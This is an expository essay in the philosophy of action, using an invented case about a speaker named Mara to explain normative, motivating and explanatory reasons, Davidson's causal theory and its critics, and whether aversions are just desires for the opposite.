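# Acting for reasons: how desires, aversions and a stated "because" lead to a decision

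## What goes into a decision made for reasons?

The philosophy of action studies what people do, as distinct from what merely happens to them. One of its central subjects is acting for reasons, as when a person weighs considerations for and against an option, makes a choice, and afterwards says she did it "because" of one of them. Plato and Aristotle wrote about this, and in the eighteenth century David Hume and Immanuel Kant took sharply different views of how reason, as a faculty of the mind, guides conduct. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016, revised 2024), attention has shifted over the past sixty years from this faculty to reasons, meaning the considerations that guide or justify what someone does. Much of the modern discussion goes back to Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) and Donald Davidson's paper "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"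 (1963).

In an invented case, the organisers of an event in another city invite Mara to speak. She wants to meet a colleague there but dislikes the long journey. After some thought, she accepts. Later she hears that a storm may delay the trains.

Mara has two options, accepting and declining. An option is a course of action that the agent takes to be open to her. Her wish to meet the colleague is a desire, a state that inclines an agent towards bringing something about. Philosophers use the word "desire" more broadly than most people do. *Reasons, Desire and Intentional Actions* (Alvarez 2008) distinguishes a strong sense, tied to preference and pleasure, from a weak sense in which people want to go to the dentist even while they find the prospect repugnant. Theories of action normally use the weak sense, which includes valuing something or feeling obliged to do it. In this sense, Mara would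 still have wanted to go even if she had accepted only because she owed the organisers a favour. Her dislike of the journey is an aversion, a state that inclines an agent away from something, though philosophers dispute whether an aversion is anything more than a desire for the opposite.

Neither state is a decision, which is the event of forming an intention about a matter that had been open. An intention is the state of being settled on doing something, now or later. Mara may decide in a moment, but she needs the intention until she has given the talk. Many desires never lead to an intention to satisfy them. Alvarez mentions a person who feels like eating but has to fast before an operation, and another who would like to visit Rome but concludes that it will be too hot. Both keep the desire but choose not to make its object a goal.

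The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* (2002) also distinguishes three senses of "intention": intending to do something in the future, doing something intentionally, and doing it with a further intention. Mara intends to give the talk, buys her ticket intentionally, and buys it with the intention of getting to the city. An intentional action need not follow a decision, since she may get up and shut a window without ever having considered whether to do it.

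### Normative, motivating and explanatory reasons

A normative reason is a consideration that in fact counts for or against an action, whether or not the agent notices it. The colleague's presence in the city is a reason for Mara to go, and the length of the journey is a reason not to. The risk of a storm is also a reason not to go, and on this definition it was one even before she heard of it. Normative reasons are usually "pro tanto", which means that each counts to some extent but others may outweigh it. In the encyclopedia's example, the fact that a joke is funny is a reason to tell it, and the fact that it will embarrass someone is a reason to keep quiet. What the speaker ought to do depends on which reason outweighs or otherwise defeats the other.

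Some philosophers object to counting facts that the agent doesn't know. Judith Thomson described a person who comes home and flips a light switch, which by a freak coincidence causes a flash next door that badly burns the neighbour. If every fact bears on what one ought to do, this person ought to have left the switch alone, which many readers find hard to accept. One response is that a fact bears on what someone ought to do only if she knows it or could find it out. Another is to allow two verdicts, one based on all the facts and one based on what the agent knows or believes. On the second approach, the storm counted against Mara's trip all along, but she made no mistake in accepting before she could have known about it.

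A motivating reason is a consideration that moves the agent, whether or not it is a good one. The standard example is Othello, who kills Desdemona because he falsely believes she has been unfaithful. Her supposed infidelity moves him, although nothing favours killing her. Mara could be making a similar but less serious mistake. If her colleague has left the city without telling anyone, the prospect of meeting her still moves Mara to accept, but it gives her no normative reason to do so. Philosophers disagree about whether a falsehood counts as a "reason" at all. It sounds contradictory to say that a man's reason for hurrying was that the store was about to close, but that it was not about to close. Philosophers who find this contradictory speak of a merely "apparent" reason in such cases. The choice of term makes little difference to how we describe Othello's deliberation.

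In the reverse case, there is a good reason for what someone does, but it is not why they do it. In the encyclopedia's earlier entry, *Reasons for Action* (2009), Lancelot campaigns to save the rainforest because he hopes to impress Guinevere. Saving the rainforest may well justify the campaign, but it does not help explain what Lancelot does, because he does not care about it.

Motivating reasons can count for or against what a person chooses. When Mara accepts, the chance to meet her colleague is a pro-reason, because she takes it to favour accepting. The length of the journey is a con-reason, which she gives weight but finds outweighed. In a sense the con-reason guided her too, although it would be wrong to say that she accepted because of the long journey.

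An explanatory reason is whatever explains why someone acted. A motivating reason can usually do this, but many things explain an action without having been considerations for the agent. Alvarez gives the case of Fred, who donates much of his money to charity because he is generous. His generosity explains the donations, but it is not a consideration that makes giving attractive to him. Angie misses a party because she forgot about it, but forgetting is not a consideration in favour of staying away. If Mara accepted the invitation partly because she was in a good mood when it arrived, her mood is also a merely explanatory reason.

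The difference between what explains a decision and what the person weighs is harder to see when the explanation mentions a belief. Mara's belief that her colleague will be there helps explain why she accepts, but she weighs the colleague's presence, not her own belief. One exception comes from the philosopher John Hyman. A man goes to see his doctor because he is convinced that the security services are pursuing him, and he treats the fact that he has this conviction as his reason. A man who simply believed that they were pursuing him would run or hide.

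One consideration can play all three roles. If the colleague really is in the city, her presence favours the trip, moves Mara to make it and explains why she makes it. Some philosophers, including Jonathan Dancy, therefore prefer to speak of different questions about reasons instead of different kinds of reason. The questions still have different answers whenever someone acts on a mistake or from a motive they have not noticed.

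### Anscombe's question "Why?"

Anscombe held that intentional actions are those to which the question "Why?" applies, in the sense in which a positive answer gives a reason for acting. In *Anscombe on Acting for Reasons*, Singh sets out three ways the question can fail to apply.

An agent may do something without knowing that she is doing it. Singh imagines a man who sprays his lawn with what he thinks is weed killer but is in fact grass killer. The man can say why he is spraying the lawn, but if asked why he is putting grass killer on it, he can only express surprise. So the same behaviour can be intentional under one description and unintentional under another. If Mara happens to buy the last seat on the train, she buys a ticket intentionally but deprives the next customer of a seat unintentionally.

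The movement may also be involuntary, like the jerk that sometimes runs through the body as a person falls asleep. Or the answer to "Why?" may give evidence or a mere cause rather than a reason for acting. Suppose Mara says that she is going to be late and, when asked why, cites the storm. The storm is evidence that she will be late, so her remark was a prediction. If she says that she is going to speak in the other city and gives the meeting with her colleague as the reason, she has expressed an intention. Anscombe used this contrast to extend the test from present actions to intentions for the future. Her example of a mere cause is a person who knocked a cup off the table because something startled them. This answers the question "Why?" only when it asks for a cause rather than a reason.

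Anscombe holds that the question "Why?" still applies to an action when the answer is "for no particular reason", just as the question of how much money someone has in his pocket still applies when the answer is "none". For her, then, people can act intentionally without acting for a reason. Alvarez counts an action as intentional only if the agent does it for a reason, so she classes doodling during a phone call as voluntary but not intentional. She concedes that the issue is largely one of definition. Anscombe's wider usage has the advantage of including idle actions, though she adds that if people could only ever answer "for no particular reason", there would be no such thing as intentional action.

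Her test has an obvious weakness, which she pointed out herself. It relies on a special sense of "Why?", and the natural way to define that sense is as a request for a reason for acting, which is part of what needed explaining. To avoid this circularity, she described case by case the range of answers that the question admits, and used that range to define intentional actions. The result is a good guide to sorting cases, but it explains less about what has to be going on in the agent when she has a reason.

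### The belief-desire pair

Davidson's answer to that further question became the usual one. He held that a reason consists of two states of the agent: a "pro attitude" towards actions with a certain property, and a belief that the action in question has that property. The original version of the encyclopedia's entry, *Reasons for Action*, gives the full definition. "Pro attitude" is his term for desire in the broad sense, which covers what the agent thinks is her duty as well as what she finds pleasant. Mara has a pro attitude towards actions that would bring her together with her colleague, and she believes that accepting the invitation would do so. An aversion pairs with a belief in the same way. Mara is averse to long journeys and believes that accepting will mean making one.

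A desire and a belief both seem necessary for a reason to act. Meeting the colleague would not be Mara's reason for the trip if she did not care about meeting her, or if she thought the colleague would be elsewhere. Davidson also held that the desire and belief together cause the action, a claim that Anscombe rejected.

Alvarez accepts that people act on their desires but denies that the desire is any part of the reason for which they act. If someone sells her car to save money, her reason for selling is that it will save money. Her wanting to save money is a condition for her to act on that reason, not part of the reason itself. Alvarez supports this with linguistic evidence. Someone who says "my reason for running was that I wanted to catch the train" has stated a goal, because he could equally say that he ran in order to catch the train, whereas someone who says that he ran because he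 was late could not rephrase his answer that way.

Most philosophers now agree with her that motivating reasons are the considerations themselves, not states of mind. Part of the disagreement is about terminology, because writers who call a belief and a desire together a motivating reason often mean what others call an explanatory reason. The two uses are compatible. Mara's motivating reason is that she will meet her colleague, and she must have the belief and the desire for that consideration to motivate her.

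However, a brute urge does not seem to be enough for acting for a reason. Warren Quinn imagined a man who is disposed to turn on radios but sees nothing good about having them on. He does not appear to act for a reason. Anscombe made the stronger claim that anyone who wants something must be able to say what seems desirable about it to her, even if she is wrong about its value. Critics point to people who smash a faulty appliance in a rage while recognising that no good will come of it. It remains open whether such a person momentarily sees some good in the smashing or sees none.

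### Hobbes on deliberation

Thomas Hobbes took the opposite starting point three centuries earlier. In the sixth chapter of *Leviathan* (1651), *Of the Interior Beginnings of Voluntary Motions*, he explained decision entirely in terms of desire and aversion. He thought voluntary movement starts with small motions inside the body, which he called "endeavour". Endeavour towards something is appetite or desire, and endeavour away from it is aversion. Desire and aversion come first, and a man then calls whatever he desires good and whatever he is averse to evil.

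Hobbes used "deliberation" for the whole series of appetites, aversions, hopes and fears that arise by turns about the same thing, until the person either does it or thinks it impossible. Mara, for example, inclines towards going when she thinks of her colleague and against it when she thinks of the journey, and she hopes that the talk will go well but fears that it will not. Hobbes defined the will as the last in this series, "the last appetite in deliberating". Since other animals also have alternating appetites and fears, he concluded that they deliberate and have wills too.

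He rejected the scholastic philosophers' definition of the will as a rational appetite because it would mean that nobody could voluntarily act against reason, and people evidently do. He also defended the special place he gave the last appetite. If any earlier appetite were enough to make an action voluntary, then any earlier aversion should by the same logic make it involuntary, and a single action would be both. An act done from fear is also voluntary on this view, because an aversion can come last just as an appetite can. If Mara accepted only because she dreaded offending the organisers, she still accepted voluntarily.

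Hobbes said that the competing appetites arise as a person foresees the good and evil consequences of an action, as far along the chain as she can see. But he gave no rule for working out from the size of these goods and evils which appetite comes last, so he did not explain how one appetite wins. Nor did he explain why a decision lasts. On his account, Mara's deliberation stays open until she acts or thinks the trip impossible, and a "will" to travel that she never acts on was only an inclination.

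## What does "because" claim when someone gives a reason for acting?

When Mara says she accepted the invitation because she wanted to meet her colleague, Davidson would take her to be naming a cause of her acceptance. This view was unpopular when he published it in 1963. According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, many of his contemporaries believed that reasons could not cause anything. They thought even someone who said "Gilbert knelt because he had decided to propose to Gertrude" was not giving Gilbert's decision as a cause of his kneeling. Davidson did more than anyone to overturn this consensus, and the causal theory of action is now dominant. On this theory, a person acts for a reason when having that reason causes her action in the right way.

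### Davidson's challenge

Davidson (2001), in *Essays on Actions and Events*, describes someone who flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and unknowingly alerts a prowler that he is home. These are four true descriptions of one action. His reason for flipping the switch was that he wanted to turn on the light, but we can't say that this was his reason for alerting the prowler, even though the two were the same action. A reason explains an action only when the action is described in a way that shows what the agent saw in it.

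The desire for light and the belief that the switch would provide it meet this condition. But an agent may have several pairs of desires and beliefs that meet it and act on only one pair. Anton (2025), in *Must Indeterminate Rational Actions Be Random?*, gives an example. Gwen's uncle is on life support, and he has told her that he never wanted machines to keep him alive. She also knows that she will inherit his fortune, and she could use the money, so she has two reasons to end the treatment. But she loves her uncle and would never let anyone die for money, and she ends the treatment only because it is what he wanted.

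Davidson points out that a person can have a reason to do something, and do it, without doing it for that reason. So "she did it because she had this reason" must mean more than "she had this reason and she did it". The extra meaning can't be that the reason made the action look worthwhile to her, because a reason she did not act on may have done that too. Davidson proposes that only the reason she acted on caused her action.

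Davidson presented this as the best explanation, not as a proof. His argument loses its force if someone else can explain what separates the two reasons. He was arguing against A. I. Melden, among others, who thought that we explain an action by redescribing it in its context. For example, a driver approaching a turn raises his arm, knowing that he ought to signal and how to do it. On Melden's view, we understand the movement once we see it as signalling. Davidson replied that all of this could be true of a driver who raised his arm for another reason, such as waving to a friend. The context shows that the driver had a reason to signal, but not that he raised his arm for that reason.

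The argument assumes there is a fact about which reason a person acted on, even if she is not sure what it is. Davidson accepted that agents can be wrong about this. Someone who poisons Charles may want both to spare him pain and to get him out of the way, and she may sincerely name the more flattering motive when she acted on the other. The possibility of such mistakes fits the causal theory well, since people can easily be wrong about causes.

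### Can reasons be causes?

Davidson also had to answer the arguments that had persuaded his contemporaries. One was that a desire is a lasting state, whereas a cause has to be an event. Mara may have wanted to see her colleague for months, so the desire alone does not explain why she accepted on a particular day. Davidson replied that people often give lasting conditions as causes, as when they say a bridge collapsed because of a structural defect. Some event must also have set off the collapse, and for an action, that event is often the agent noticing something. The driver signals when he notices his turn coming up, and Mara accepts after she reads the invitation.

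Another argument against treating reasons as causes was that a cause must be logically distinct from its effect, and wanting to turn on the light seems too closely connected in meaning with turning it on. Davidson replied that logical connections hold between descriptions, not between the events themselves. "The cause of the fire caused the fire" is trivially true, but the fire still had a cause. In any case, wanting to turn on the light doesn't entail turning it on.

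A more serious objection came from Hume's view that causal claims imply general laws. There is no reliable law that people who want to meet a colleague accept invitations to speak in the colleague's city. Davidson agreed, and thought no refinement would turn such generalisations into precise laws. But someone who sees a rock break a window knows what broke it without knowing a law that predicts which blows break which windows. A causal claim implies only that some law covers the case, perhaps in terms quite different from those of the claim. If a hurricane reported on page 5 of Tuesday's *Times* causes a catastrophe reported on page 13 of Wednesday's *Tribune*, nobody would look for a law about events reported on those pages. Likewise, the laws that cover Mara's acceptance may belong to neurology or physics.

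This reply raises a problem about the content of desires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on action uses Fred Dretske's example of a soprano whose singing shatters a glass. The sound breaks the glass, and the meaning of her words is irrelevant. We assume that the content of Mara's desire does matter, and that she accepts partly because she wants to meet her colleague and not, say, to avoid her. If the only laws that cover her action are physical, it is hard to see how the content could matter. Davidson does not explain this, and nobody else has a very good theory of it either.

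### The climber and "in the right way"

In a 1973 paper, Davidson himself described what became the best-known problem for the causal theory. A climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would achieve this. This desire and belief so unnerve him that his grip loosens. They give him a reason to let go and cause him to do so, but he does not choose to let go or do it intentionally. Philosophers call such cases "deviant causation", and the words "in the right way" are there to exclude them.

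The philosopher Bill Brewer argues that the climber's grip loosened because of his belief and desire, but not because they were a reason to let go. A sudden memory of an earlier fall, which would have been no reason to let go, might have loosened it just as well. The belief and desire affected him much as the soprano's voice affected the glass. So "in the right way" has to exclude any case where a reason causes a movement but it makes no difference what the reason favours.

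It also has to exclude some accidents that happen after the agent has acted. In an example that Davidson credits to Daniel Bennett, a man shoots at someone and misses, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. The man fired intentionally and wanted the victim dead, but he doesn't seem to have killed him intentionally. David Armstrong proposed that the result must come about roughly as the agent had reasoned that it would. The gunman expected a bullet to kill his victim, not a herd of pigs, so this condition rules out the case.

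Armstrong's condition helps less with the climber, because the problem arises inside him, before he has done anything. Davidson considered adding that the belief and desire must first cause the climber to want to loosen his hold. But they could cause this further desire in an odd way, or the desire could itself unnerve him.

A more promising repair requires the desire and belief to cause an intention, and the intention to cause the movement. This correctly implies that the climber did not let go intentionally, because he never formed an intention to do so, but it fails in another of the encyclopedia's cases. A waiter intends to startle his boss by knocking over a stack of glasses. The thought of his bad-tempered boss's reaction unsettles him so much that he staggers into the stack and knocks it over. His intention caused the result he intended, but he did not knock the glasses over intentionally.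 The repair therefore only moves the problem from the link between reason and action to the link between intention and action.

Alfred Mele has suggested that the intention must trigger and sustain the action directly, not by way of some other action. This seems to exclude the waiter, whose intention affects his body only through an attack of nerves. Scott Sehon has objected that it may exclude too much. When a person raises her arm, her muscles contract first, and on Davidson's own view contracting them is something she does intentionally under some description. Her intention would then move her arm only by way of an earlier action, and most ordinary movements would fail Mele's test. But if, as Jennifer Hornsby holds, the action begins inside the body before the arm moves, the intention could still govern it directly.

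The word "sustain" may be more useful than "directly". A waiter who knocks over glasses on purpose can correct his aim or stop halfway, whereas one who staggers can't. But an intention could presumably sustain a movement by an abnormal causal route, so we would again have to add that it must do so in the right way. Davidson despaired of spelling out what the right way is.

This is a serious gap in the causal theory as a definition of acting for a reason. But the climber and the waiter show only that a reason can cause an action without being the reason for which the agent acts. Davidson's original argument requires only the weaker claim that no one acts for a reason that has no causal influence on what she does, and these examples don't refute that. A separate objection to his argument is that outweighed reasons also seem to influence people. Those who reject the causal theory altogether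 have to show that "because" can have a non-causal meaning.

### Intentions and goals in place of causes

Carl Ginet offers the most direct alternative. As Anton quotes him, a person did something in order to satisfy a desire if, while doing it, she "intended of that action that it contribute to satisfying" the desire. He adds that this requires no causal connection between the desire and the action. Suppose the organisers also offered Mara a fee, and she would have been glad of the money. For Ginet, she accepted in order to meet her colleague if she intended her acceptance to help bring about the meeting. If she did not also intend it to help her get the fee, she did not accept for the fee.

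This answers Davidson's challenge, because it says what separates the reason Mara acted on from the one she merely had. It also deals easily with the climber, who did not intend the loosening of his grip to achieve anything. But an intention might accompany an action without making any difference to it. Suppose Mara accepts every invitation from these organisers out of habit, and would have accepted this one whatever she intended. As she accepts, she also intends her acceptance to lead to the meeting. Ginet's condition is met, but many people would say the meeting was a welcome extra and not why she accepted. If we require the intention to have made a difference to whether she accepted, it starts to look like a cause.

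Ginet could reply that explaining an action means making clear what the agent was aiming at, not how the action came about. Her aim is often all we want to know when we ask someone why she is doing something. But the reply is less satisfying when we already know that she had two aims and want to know which one led her to act.

Anton thinks Ginet could call himself a causalist without changing his view, because Aristotle used "cause" broadly enough to include an action's purpose. But Davidson meant "cause" in the ordinary sense in which a rock causes a window to break. If Ginet accepted the word in Aristotle's sense, he and Davidson would still disagree about whether Mara's desire brought about her acceptance.

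Other philosophers give a teleological account of "because", which explains it in terms of goals. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, George Wilson thinks that when we state the intention with which someone acted, we mean that she directed her action at a certain objective. On this view, when Mara says that she accepted because she wanted to meet her colleague, she mentions the desire to identify her goal, not to name a cause. Most causal theorists agree that people explain actions by citing goals, but they add that the goal of an action is just a goal the agent had that caused her behaviour in the right way. Sehon has criticised this attempt to reduce goals to causes.

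Wilson and Sehon can say that the waiter did not direct his stagger at anything, so they do not need a clause about the right kind of causation. They can also point out that causal theorists have not completed their reduction until they spell out that clause. Wilson and Sehon's answer to Davidson is that Mara directed her acceptance at the meeting and not at the fee, but one can ask what makes this true. If they take the direction of an action as basic, they have named the difference between the two reasons without explaining it. If they explain the direction by what guided her behaviour, they seem to be appealing to causes again.

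Abraham Roth has suggested that an explanation of an action could give both its goal and its cause. When an animal sweats because it needs to cool down, the need triggers the sweating, and cooling down is what the sweating is for. If actions can be explained in the same way, the teleological accounts describe something that Davidson's theory does not emphasize, but they do not show that reasons are not causes.

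Brian McLaughlin argues differently for a non-causal account. If Mara accepted in order to meet her colleague, then in accepting she was trying to meet her. Her acceptance was part of this attempt, or the whole of it. Since a cause must be wholly distinct from its effect, the attempt did not cause the acceptance. Michael Thompson also starts from explanations that place one action within a larger one, such as "I am breaking an egg because I am making an omelette". Both philosophers describe a common use of "because" that causal theorists tend to neglect. However, Mara's acceptance was a step towards both earning the fee and meeting her colleague, so we still need to know what made it part of an attempt at one and not the other.

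Another motive for a non-causal account of "because" comes from Jaegwon Kim's argument that one event cannot have two complete and independent explanations. If neuroscientists could one day give a complete causal explanation of Mara's acceptance, her desire might seem to have no causal role left. An explanation that states her goal without making any claim about causes would not conflict with theirs. But we would still need to explain what distinguishes the reason a person acted on from the other reasons she had.

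### Are reasons states of mind or facts?

Alvarez and Dancy hold, against Davidson, that Mara's reason is normally what she believes, namely that by accepting she will meet her colleague.

The hardest cases for this view are those in which people say they acted "because I wanted to". In *Reasons, Desires and Intentional Actions*, Alvarez argues that they are not giving their reason. Someone who says this about selling her car may be telling the questioner to mind his own business, and someone who says it about returning stolen property may mean that nobody forced him. A person may also mean that they simply felt like it, which for Alvarez implies that they did not act for a reason at all. She also considers a man at a lecture who longs to pick a thread off the jacket in front of him. He resists until the urge becomes so distracting that he gives in. Even here, she says, his reason is that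 removing the thread will let him concentrate, not that he wants to remove it.

Dancy's main argument is that people must be able to act for good reasons. The good reason to take an umbrella is a fact about the weather. If the reasons that move people were always states of mind, nobody's reason for taking an umbrella could be the fact that makes it a good idea. One reply is that a person acts for a good reason if she is in a state of mind whose content is a good reason, such as believing truly that it is raining. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on reasons is doubtful about this reply. If it means that the content moves her, it concedes Dancy's point. If it means that the state of mind itself is the good reason, it hardly engages with his argument. Susanne Mantel responds more directly by denying that the reason that moves someone must be identical to the reason that favours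 her action.

Dancy and Alvarez seem to be right about what people weigh when they deliberate, but this does not answer Davidson's challenge. Mara believes that she will meet her colleague and that she will earn a fee. Both considerations favour accepting, and even if we call them facts rather than states of mind, we still do not know which one she acted on. Dancy and Alvarez would say that she acted in the light of one and not the other, but Davidson wanted to explain that difference.

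A causal theorist can accept their view of reasons. The theorist can say that Mara acted on the prospect of meeting her colleague because her belief in that prospect and her desire for it caused her to accept. Alvarez's denial that desires are reasons leaves open whether they cause actions.

### Acting on a false belief

The nature of reasons matters more when the agent is mistaken. Suppose Joe runs to the station because he believes he is late, but he has plenty of time. Most philosophers would say that "Joe ran because he was late" is then false. They regard explanations as factive, meaning that a true explanation can't appeal to something false. For example, a bridge can't have collapsed because of a crack it didn't have. The correct explanation is that Joe ran because he believed he was late. Alvarez gives a similar example, in which Sarah buys a new phone because she thinks someone has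 stolen her old one.

Davidson's theory can account for such cases, because for him the belief explains the action whether it is true or false. If I step on your toes to get back at you for stepping on mine, my belief that you stepped on mine explains my action. This suggests an argument against Dancy. If Joe really had been late, he might have run in exactly the same way, after exactly the same thoughts. It seems odd to say that his belief explains his running when he is wrong about being late, but his lateness explains it when he is right.

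Dancy can reply that a belief may be necessary for an explanation without being part of it. If Joe is late, the fact that he is late explains why he runs, and his awareness of it is only what Dancy calls an "enabling condition". This fits the way people talk, since "he ran because he was late" sounds like a complete explanation when it is true. But the reply does not help when Joe is wrong about being late, because then there is no such fact to explain why he runs.

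In 2000 Dancy accepted a surprising consequence of his view: an explanation can be true even if what does the explaining is false. On this view, "because he was late" can explain why Joe ran even if Joe was not late. Few philosophers could accept this, and Dancy gave it up in 2014. He now says the explanation is that Joe ran for the reason that he was late. This can be true even if Joe was not late, so the explanation no longer depends on a falsehood. However, it takes for granted the relation of acting "for the reason that", which Davidson had asked philosophers to explain. According to the encyclopedia's entry, it also makes what explains Joe's running different from what motivates it, although Dancy had wanted them to be the same.

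There is less agreement about whether "Joe's reason for running was that he was late" can be true if he wasn't late. Hornsby allows two kinds of reason for acting, facts and things that the agent believes, so for her Joe's reason was something he believed. She must therefore say that there was no reason for Joe to run but that he ran for a reason, which is awkward unless we distinguish the two senses of "reason". Alvarez would say that he acted on a merely apparent reason. The way people correct themselves gives Alvarez some support. If I say that Lisa's reason for going to a party is that James will be there, and you tell me that he won't, I would not repeat the claim but would say instead that she thinks he will be there.

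Even a true belief that he is late may not be enough to make it true that Joe ran because he was late. Suppose that Joe is late, but believes it only because he has misread the clock. Philosophers such as John Hyman hold that a person acts in the light of a fact only if he knows it, and that Joe doesn't know he is late because he is right only by luck. Dustin Locke disagrees that knowledge is required. He imagines a man driving through countryside full of fake barns, who happens to see the one real barn and drives towards it. Many philosophers deny that the man knows it is a barn, since he could easily have been looking at a fake, but Locke thinks the man is still guided by the fact that a barn is there. The two examples may be less alike than they seem, because the driver can see the barn, whereas Joe's belief has no connection with the fact that he is late, and he would have run just the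 same if he had been early.

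## Is an aversion just a desire for the opposite?

Mara dislikes long journeys. "Mara wants to avoid long journeys" seems to describe the same state of mind. If such pairs of descriptions always do, then an aversion to something is just a desire that it not happen, and a theory of decision doesn't need to treat aversions separately. A similar question arises about reasons, because the length of the journey counts against accepting the invitation but isn't obviously a reason for doing something else.

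### The case for the reduction

Hobbes treated appetite and aversion as motions in opposite directions. Descartes thought they were a single passion. Ayars (2024), in *Attraction, Aversion, and Meaning in Life*, quotes his argument that anyone who seeks riches necessarily avoids poverty, and anyone who avoids disease seeks health. The philosopher Wayne Sumner makes a similar point about someone who hopes for a dry afternoon. We can describe her as wanting it not to rain, as averse to rain, or as wanting dry weather, but the same weather will please her whichever we choose. Sumner concludes that we gain nothing by adding aversion to the theory.

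The reduction also seems good enough for explaining what people do. Ayars imagines a party guest who crosses the room to talk to someone. The guest may feel drawn to this person, or may be afraid of looking antisocial. Either way, the guest prefers talking to not talking and believes that crossing the room will make it possible, which explains the action. Ayars accepts that this explanation may be sufficient, although she thinks the guest has a different kind of desire in each case.

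### Relief and delight

In *The Humean Theory of Motivation Reformulated and Defended* (2009), Neil Sinhababu distinguishes positive desires from aversions by the feelings they bring. Someone with a positive desire for a delicious meal is delighted to learn that she will get it and disappointed to learn that she won't. Someone with an aversion to missing a flight is relieved to learn that she will catch it, and feels anxiety or dread when it looks as if she won't.

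He also describes a man sitting outside who moves away when bees gather round him, to avoid being stung. The man feels anxious, whereas a positive desire to remain unstung would make him feel disappointed. Self-interest alone doesn't explain his anxiety, because an investor who hopes to buy land that will rise in value is also acting out of self-interest, but he feels excited, and then disappointed if the land turns out not to be for sale.

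Sinhababu uses the distinction to explain why people say they are doing what they have to do, not what they want to do. For example, a teacher has promised to return his students' papers in the morning, and friends invite him to a party. The party seems exciting, but he dreads facing the students empty-handed. Some philosophers take the special feeling of obligation as evidence that something other than desire moves him. Sinhababu replies that an aversion to breaking the promise would feel exactly like this, and that people who say they have "no desire" to do their duty mean they have no positive desire.

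Aversions also seem to direct attention differently from desires. A person who has to give a friend bad news tends to dwell on how upset the friend will be, and hardly thinks about how the friend will benefit from knowing. Sinhababu adds in his *Précis of Humean Nature* (2018) that people who fear spiders notice spiders in a scene before harmless household objects.

A reductionist could reply that these feelings depend on what a person expects. A traveller with a ticket takes her flight for granted, so only bad news can affect her much, whereas a hungry person does not take a delicious meal for granted. If he had booked a table months ago and heard that the kitchen might close, he might well feel anxious too. One kind of desire would then produce both sets of feelings. This plausibly explains the meal and the flight, but it works less well when two people have the same expectations. After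 hearing the same forecast, one person may dread clouds while another looks forward to clear skies.

An aversion is also distinct from the feelings it produces. Sinhababu is averse to being naked in public. Vividly imagining it makes him uncomfortable, but the aversion usually gives him no feeling when he gets dressed in the morning, so it must be a lasting state that produces the feelings only in some conditions. According to the abstract of his dissertation, *A treatise of humean nature*, it is only contingently true that desire comes in two flavours, so a creature could presumably have desires without that difference. Peter Carruthers's *Pleasure and Desire* ties desire to feeling much more closely. It describes a desire as a representation of an outcome with pleasure built into it, and a repulsion as one with displeasure built in. On that view an aversion can't be just a desire for the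 opposite, because picturing a missed flight with displeasure is different from picturing a caught one with pleasure.

Sinhababu holds that every aversion is a desire for the opposite. He counts an aversion to missing the flight as a desire not to miss it, because it motivates, directs attention and affects feelings as other desires do. But he denies that every desire for the opposite is an aversion. A person who wants not to be unknown may dread obscurity, or she may simply be attracted to fame.

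### Ants and television

The other main argument concerns well-being, or how well someone's life goes for them. Many philosophers believe that getting what you want is good for you and not getting it is bad for you, both in proportion to how strongly you want it. In *Attraction, Aversion, and Asymmetrical Desires*, Pallies (2022) argues that no single attitude fits this description.

He has a strong desire not to have ants all over him. If an ant researcher spilled a bucket of them on him, he would be much worse off than someone who didn't care about ants. But on an ordinary day without ants, he is hardly better off than that person. He also daydreams about appearing on television. An interview would make him much better off than someone with no interest in television, but he is hardly worse off than that person when no reporter stops him. The argument depends on comparing him with someone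 indifferent, because an ant-free day would look like a large benefit if we compared it with a day of ants.

Pallies illustrates this with numbers he says not to take too seriously. Satisfying the desire about ants is worth +1 and frustrating it −5, while for television the figures are +5 and −1. Suppose that satisfying a desire of strength *s* adds *a* × *s* to well-being and frustrating it subtracts *b* × *s*, with *a* and *b* the same for every desire. The ratio of gain to loss is then always *a*/*b*. A pessimist may think that frustration matters more than satisfaction, and an optimist the reverse, but neither view allows the ratio to be 1/5 for ants and 5 for television.

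He concludes that desires usually combine attraction, which is roughly Sinhababu's positive desire, with aversion. Getting what attracts us is good for us, but missing it is not in itself bad. The reverse holds for aversion, where getting the thing is bad for us but avoiding it is not in itself good. If avoiding it were good, we could improve our lives by learning to dread remote disasters that never happen.

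A defender of the single attitude might say that these desires are weak only while their objects seem remote, and that if they became vivid, they would have strong effects both when satisfied and when frustrated. Pallies replies with two cases in which he is briefly mistaken. In one, he passes a shop window, sees himself on a screen and believes he is on television, but the screen is only showing a live picture of the street. In the other, he wakes from a dream about ants and takes the tickle of the sheets for insects. Each desire is vivid for a moment. But if he simply laughs at his mistake at the shop, his frustrated desire to be on television has not made him much worse off, and in bed, his satisfied desire to be free of insects has not made him much better off.

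Shelly Kagan objects that if attraction and aversion are separate attitudes, a person could have both towards the same feature of something, and it would then be both good and bad for her in itself. Pallies does not find this troubling. He imagines sharing a long car ride with Bill, an old school friend he no longer has much in common with, and thinks the ride could well be both good and bad for him. He suggests that good and bad may mix like white and black pigments instead of cancelling out like positive and negative numbers. He adds that Kagan's problem also arises for a theory with one attitude, since a person can want something and want it not to happen.

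These examples are persuasive to anyone who already thinks satisfying desires matters to well-being, but we learn less from them about action. Pallies himself says the strength of a desire is something like the sum of the attraction and the aversion in it. If a spirit offered clear skies for a fee, both delight at the sun and dread of clouds would make a person willing to pay more. A reductionist could therefore concede the whole point about well-being and still use one kind of desire to predict what people choose.

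Ayars applies the distinction to action with the example of a professor who teaches only to avoid being fired, marks essays only to avoid her students' anger and does research only because she fears insignificance. Ayars thinks that even if the professor succeeds at all of this, her work will feel empty in a way that it would not if something about it attracted her. Ayars also suggests a test for political activists. If an activist were moved only by aversion to injustice, a painless end to the world would give him everything he wanted. Most activists would not be satisfied with that, because they are also attracted to a more just world.

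The test shows a difference in what people would choose, but a reductionist can explain it by what the activists want. Wanting there to be no injustice is different from wanting a just society, because only the second requires that a society exist. The professor is harder to explain this way, since her fear of failure and another professor's love of the work could lead to the same lectures. The case for two kinds of desire therefore rests mainly on how people feel and how well their lives go, and only slightly on what they do.

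### Reasons against an option

Reasons against an option need not be a distinct kind of reason, even if aversions are a distinct kind of attitude. The trip would also make Mara miss a concert at home that she is looking forward to. This counts against accepting, but it depends on an attraction, not an aversion.

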